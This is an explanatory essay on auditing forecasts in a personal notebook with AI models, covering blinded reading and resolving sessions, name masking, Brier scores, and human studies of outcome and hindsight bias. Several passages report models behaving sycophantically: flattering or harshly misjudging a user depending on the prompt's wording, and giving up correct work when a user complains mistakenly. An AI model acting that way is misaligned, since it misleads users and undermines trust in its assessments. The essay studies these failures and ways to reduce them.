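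A notebook is harder to disguise than a dispute between two neighbours because it may mention the owner's job, children and street. An assistant with memory may also add the owner's profile to every new session unless somebody turns memory off. A model may recognise a well-known blogger by style, as one critic of Karpathy's project feared. A private person's notes are safer, but a copy given only one person's notes may infer that they belong to the user, so it may help to mix in someone else's. Even an imperfect disguise may be useful. In tests on 17 models, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that adopting a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate. None of this hides how the forecasts turned out, because the copy has the same training as the original.

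### When a model is told to be critical

GPT-4.1's reversal shows a risk of asking for brutal honesty. A model that becomes biased against its user will interpret the note about the ferry company as meaning 15%, and the owner may believe it because a harsh verdict sounds more honest than a kind one. The owner could then stop reading a good source.

*How Grok's flattery offended me and how that led to a pilot* describes a small pilot in which Corbinuw asked three models to judge a person from the same conversation, changing only the wording of the request. Grok gave one conversation 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it like a teacher. When asked to be as critical as possible, it gave 4 and wrote that the person had no real interest in technical details, although the conversation contained a technical discussion of cosmology. One person ran the pilot by hand on two conversations, so it is only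 an illustration, but it shows how a critical prompt can produce a false criticism as well as a lower score.

Training a model to resist its users carries a similar risk, because the model may also reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), older models trained on examples of how not to be sycophantic made mistakes and then accepted the right answer from the user only 27% to 47% of the time. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, likewise argue that a good remedy has to stop models from giving in to pressure without stopping them from responding to evidence. This matters when the owner disputes the grades. Some complaints will be special pleading, but the owner may also know what an abbreviation meant or remember an entry the assistant overlooked.

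In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) found a way to do better on both counts. Before the model reads the user's reply, it writes down its main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it is. If the reply is a vague complaint about a well-supported claim, the model keeps the claim and asks what exactly is wrong. If the complaint is specific, the model checks it and changes the claim only if it finds an error.

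Bui tested this on five Gemini models, mainly with computer code that the models had written or reviewed. In one test, mistaken complaints led the weakest model to spoil correct work 28% of the time and the newest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, 9% of the time. Neither model did so when it had the written record. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little, and telling a model to be stubborn worked only by making it reject good advice too. The strongest model had less to gain from the record, and in a small test on 20 professional reports, it sometimes accepted a mistaken complaint with the record but never without it.

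Bui didn't test the method on forecast audits, but it suits them well. Before the owner sees the grade for the ferry note, the assistant would record its 35% and the phrases it based that number on. If the owner then says this is unfair, the assistant should keep the number and ask what it missed. If the owner points to an entry from 5 October about selling a season ticket because the boats might stop, the assistant should read that entry and may well raise the number. But if the owner only remembers being almost certain, the assistant should stay at 35%, because that memory may have changed when the company went bankrupt.

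## An audit that keeps the outcome from the reader

A fresh copy of a model can judge a note without information about who wrote it, but it still has information about how most public events turned out. Researchers who audited intelligence reports had a similar problem, because the people best qualified to read the old reports had also followed the news. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) partly addressed this by having some people read the forecasts and others determine whether they came true.

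### Separate people for reading and resolving

Lehner and colleagues took forecasts from 14 documents on world politics. Nine came from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified summaries of US National Intelligence Estimates. The forecasts were typically vague, for example that somebody had "a fair chance" of election or that Iran would end up "backing down".

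The researchers first listed every unconditional forecast, 237 events in all, keeping close to the original wording even when it was very hard to resolve. Experienced professionals then read each document and wrote down the probability it implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor these probabilities, decided whether each event had happened. They couldn't tell from the wording of their list whether an event had been predicted or ruled out.

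Three people read all 14 documents. Their probabilities had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 means exact agreement. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. When two resolvers both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 88% of the time. The resolvers never settled on an outcome for 50 of the 237 events.

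Neither the readers nor the resolvers agreed among themselves on one forecast. A 2007 Estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. One resolver said that it had happened, and another said that it hadn't.

The inferred probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 happened. The average error was large, but Lehner and colleagues point out that such documents leave out easy forecasts, which makes any forecaster look inaccurate. People's notebooks probably leave out easy forecasts too, which is another reason to compare their forecasts with a baseline.

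The resolvers did not see the forecasts, but most of the readers were not blind to the outcomes. They read 11 of the documents years after the events and only three near the start of the forecast period. If hindsight had influenced the late readings, they should look more accurate than the early ones. Among comparable Stratfor documents, the late readings were less accurate. Their probabilities missed the outcomes by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the early readings.

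This is weak evidence against hindsight bias, because the early and late readers had different documents. In the early group, 14 of the 23 events that didn't happen came from a single forecast about Sudan, for which the readers had inferred an average probability of only 7.5%. A better test would give both groups the same document. Lehner and colleagues don't claim that their result is general, and they recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

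### When the writers recorded the numbers

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts by analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts had put a numerical probability beside most of their unconditional forecasts in internal versions of their reports, so nobody had to infer those probabilities. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded. Mandel and Barnes don't say in the main text whether the experts saw the analysts' probabilities.

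The Brier score over 1,514 forecasts was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 28% for the documents that Lehner and colleagues studied. Some information may have been lost in that study when writers put their beliefs into words and readers turned the words into numbers. But the analysts and questions also differed, so the comparison can't show how much was lost.

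The main score leaves out many forecasts. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because words like "could" and "might" seemed too imprecise to convert into one, and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether these gaps mattered. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly true raised the Brier score to 0.090, and giving the unnumbered forecasts a probability of 50% raised it to 0.097. An auditor can easily repeat this check, which is more informative than dropping the difficult forecasts without saying so.

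A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration. So words can express usable probabilities, at least when professional analysts choose them carefully. People may use these words less consistently in a private notebook.

### The same care with a different ending

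Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether changing an outcome would change reviewers' judgments, which neither of the audits above did. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, they took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient and wrote a copy of each, identical except that temporary injuries became permanent and permanent ones temporary. They then asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

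When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When it was changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. Baron and Hershey found this outcome bias in experiments with students, and here specialists showed it when judging their own field. A commentary on PSNet, a patient-safety site, advises keeping the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes, and the same advice applies to anyone reading an old forecast.

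### How a model reads "possible"

Models can also let what they know affect how they read other people's words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models sentences in which somebody believes that a statement is "likely", "possible" or "doubtful", and asked how probable that person thinks it is. Some of the statements were true and others false. Whether a statement is true shouldn't change the answer, since the question is only about the person's belief.

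The six models that otherwise agreed best with people gave answers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was much smaller among people. For the word "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points.

If a 7-point gap added 3.5 points to the inferred probability of each event that happened and subtracted 3.5 from the others, the measured skill in the example with five notes would rise from 0.144 to 0.245. But these models are old, and the statements were trivia rather than forecasts. Current models may do better, as those in Jhang's experiment did when told to set an outcome aside.

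Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 mostly newer models on 11 probability expressions alone, with no statement to believe or doubt. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave somewhat higher numbers. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in earlier studies of people. These higher readings change the score, but they aren't hindsight bias because they affect hits and misses alike. Comparing a model's readings of common phrases with the human averages would reveal the difference.

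### A design for an assistant

An assistant can divide an audit in the same way by giving each task to a new session with memory turned off. The design in the table combines the human audits with methods researchers have tried on models. They have tested some of its parts, but nobody has tested the full design.

| Task | What the session sees | What the auditor withholds |
|---|---|---|
| List the forecasts | The original notes | Search results and later notes |
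| Remove names and dates | One note | Everything else |
| Infer a probability | The masked note and the event | Names, dates, owner, outcome and search |
| Resolve the event | The event, its definition and its deadline | The note, its owner and its probability |
| Find a baseline | The event and the date of the note | The note's probability |
| Explain the result | Everything | Permission to change the grades |

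Before the audit begins, the owner copies the dated notes and saved articles into a folder that nobody edits. If the note-taking program keeps old versions, the owner should put the earliest one in the folder.

In the listing session, the model copies every statement about the future word for word and records the event, its deadline and what would count as the event happening. It finishes this list before anyone looks up an outcome. Its training data may still include the outcomes and lead it to leave out forecasts that failed, so a person should compare a random sample of the notes with the list. Conditional forecasts go on a separate list, and repeated forecasts count once.

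An auditor could mask the notes by adapting a procedure from *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports. A model marks the revealing passages, which are checked against the original text and then replaced with placeholders. A simple program should make the replacements so that the model can't rewrite the rest of the sentence. Dates should become intervals, because "this year" means something different in January and in November.

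Several sessions then read each masked note. Each session gives a probability and the phrases it is based on, or answers that the note can't be read. Two other sessions search for the outcome and cite their evidence, and they may answer "can't tell". The baseline has to be a price or base rate recorded before the note's date. Notes without a baseline can still have a Brier score, but they can't count towards a comparison with the baseline.

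Finally, a program computes the scores with a formula chosen in advance. With the scores, the assistant must list every note that it couldn't read or resolve. In both human audits, about a fifth of the forecasts the researchers tried to resolve had no clear outcome, so an assistant that reports no unresolved forecasts in a private notebook has probably judged some that it should have left unresolved.

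### One note through all the steps

In an invented example, the owner writes on 14 March, "Halden still says the Marsh Lane factory opens this year. I doubt it, the permits aren't in. Dan thinks I'm too gloomy."

The listing session records the event as "the factory opens by 31 December" and defines opening as making goods for sale. After masking, the note begins, "Company A still says the Place B factory opens this year, with nine months left." The masked note keeps the doubts and the missing permits but replaces Dan's name with "Person C". Three reading sessions infer probabilities of 20%, 25% and 30% that the factory will open in time, for an average of 25%.

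The resolving sessions get the real names because they have to search for the factory. They learn that the mayor cut a ribbon in November but production began the following February, so the answer under the definition is no. For the baseline, another session finds a regional report from the previous autumn, in which six of ten new factories had opened in the promised year.

The note's Brier score is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the baseline's is 0.6² = 0.36, so the note's score is better by about 0.30. If the auditor had waited to define "opens" and then counted the ribbon-cutting as an opening, the scores would have been 0.5625 and 0.16, and the note's would have been worse by about 0.40. The auditor can now write that the owner gave the opening about a 25% chance when similar factories opened on time 60% of the time, but shouldn't write that the owner knew the factory would be late.

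### Swapping the outcome and the owner

To test the reading sessions, the auditor can show the reader the same private note, like the one about the kitchen, in two separate sessions, reporting in one that the event happened and in the other that it didn't, much as Caplan and colleagues did with anaesthesiologists. The reader's bias is the difference between the probabilities the reader gives in the first and second sessions, averaged over all the notes.

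To detect flattery, the auditor should run the outcome swap twice, once describing the notes as the user's own and once as a stranger's. Changing only the owner isn't enough, because a model that hasn't been shown the outcome can't identify which probability would make the owner look good. These invented results are averages over 40 notes.

| Stated owner | Told that it happened | Told that it didn't | Difference |
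|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| The user | 58% | 44% | 14 points |

The first row shows that knowing the outcome shifts the readings by 8 points even when the notes belong to a stranger. Saying that the notes are the user's accounts for the other 6 points.

If the difference for a single note typically varies by about 10 points around the average, an audit of 40 notes can measure the 8-point shift to within about 3 points, while an audit of ten notes can measure it only to within about 7. The extra 6 points for ownership are harder to measure because they are a difference between two differences. With 40 notes, the margin is about 4.5 points, so this result would only just be distinguishable from zero.

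In the actual audit the reader gets neither the outcome nor the owner, so the test shows how much a leak could distort the results. Suppose the model recognises half of the events despite the masking, and recognising an outcome affects it as much as being told. An 8-point difference would then mean a shift of about 4 points towards the outcome for each recognised note, or 2 points on average across all notes. The real effect could be larger, because it is hard to stop a model from using what it learned in training.

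Subtracting the average shift from every note would be a mistake, because the effect can vary greatly between phrases, as it did for "possible". If the shift is too large, the auditor should change the model or the instructions and test again on different notes, because the new instructions may work only on the notes the auditor used to choose them.

### Events the model recognises anyway

Masking works badly for famous events. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), models read business news with the company's name removed and chose the company from four candidates. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for guesses based only on how much news each company had. An open model called Laya was right 32% of the time. A model that recognises less may be the better choice for reading notes, provided it can interpret hedged language.

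Automatic masking also leaves some names in the text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a standard program for finding names missed 10% to 13% of the mentions. Even removing every name would leave descriptions that fit only one person, such as the 44th president of a powerful country.

The auditor can look for recognisable notes by giving the masked versions to separate sessions and asking what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a similar idea, that a model will commit to an answer if it has memorised later coverage and should otherwise abstain. The auditor should then report scores for the recognised and unrecognised notes separately. A better score on the recognised notes would be a warning sign of hindsight bias, though famous events may also have been easier to predict.

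A fixed table of probabilities for phrases like "likely" is safer for these notes, because the outcome can't affect its numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of how people interpret such phrases. In two of them, "likely" corresponded to about 70%. A program could look up the number without any model reading the note. But the table has no entry for "I doubt it, the permits aren't in", and people use the same word for very different probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%.

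The reader could also be a model trained only on older text. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each cutoff year, and its 2020 model became steadily worse at predicting company headlines from after that year. Such a model may lack the knowledge to supply a baseline, but interpreting a phrase like "I doubt it" requires much less knowledge of the world. Auditors would still need to test whether it interprets hedges well enough.

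### Notes that blinding can't repair

Freezing the notes prevents new edits but doesn't restore entries that the owner shortened after the event. Old backups and emails can show how often this happened. If the owner changed five of the 50 entries that also survive in a backup, the auditor should expect similar changes among the rest.

Removing a name can also remove the forecast. Masking can turn "This bank is the next Lehman", which predicts a collapse, into "Company A is the next Company B", which predicts nothing. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) notes more generally that names and numbers can help a reader interpret a text as well as identify its subject. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces such details with similar ones from another text, which keeps the sentences natural but still distorts their meaning somewhat. If the owner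 had written about Lehman and the program substituted a bank that survived, the forecast would be reversed. An auditor can measure this damage by having the model read some private notes with and without the masking. Where a name carries the meaning, a short description such as "a bank that had collapsed" would preserve it, but would also make the note easier to recognise.

Reading a vague note in more sessions doesn't make it clearer. The three readings of the forecast about Turkey average 50%, which reflects disagreement about what the sentence meant but could be mistaken for a forecast of even odds. The auditor could decide beforehand to treat a note as unreadable if its readings differ by more than 30 percentage points.

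That rule works only if the readers differ enough to disagree. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers varied much less than people's. Petridis and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. Five matching answers from one model therefore don't show that a note is clear. It would help to use several models and to have a person read some of the notes without knowing the outcomes.

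### Looking for hindsight in the wording

A model could also search the notes and the final explanation for language that makes an outcome sound obvious. The results from *BAIT* suggest that it would miss much of this language. Two trained annotators labelled 50 news articles for nine kinds of biasing language, and a third person settled the final labels. Eleven articles contained hindsight bias. After seeing ten labelled examples, six leading models flagged it in an average of 7.5 articles, some of them wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.7, so on average it missed at least nine of the eleven.

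Even people found it hard to locate the biased words. The annotators agreed more on whether an article contained hindsight bias than on any of the other eight biases, but they agreed least on which words showed it. The models had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook with examples, so better instructions might help the models. News articles are also much longer and more polished than most private notes.

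Such a detector is more useful for the explanation than for the notes. If it flags "you saw the delay coming", the owner can check the sentence in seconds, so a false alarm does little harm. But a note it doesn't flag may still have lost contrary evidence in a later edit, because leaving out a strike or a budget dispute doesn't add any wording to detect. With or without a detector, the explanation should print the original sentence and the inferred probability beside each claim about what the owner expected. A reader who sees "I doubt it" and 25% next to "you knew" can tell that the claim is exaggerated.
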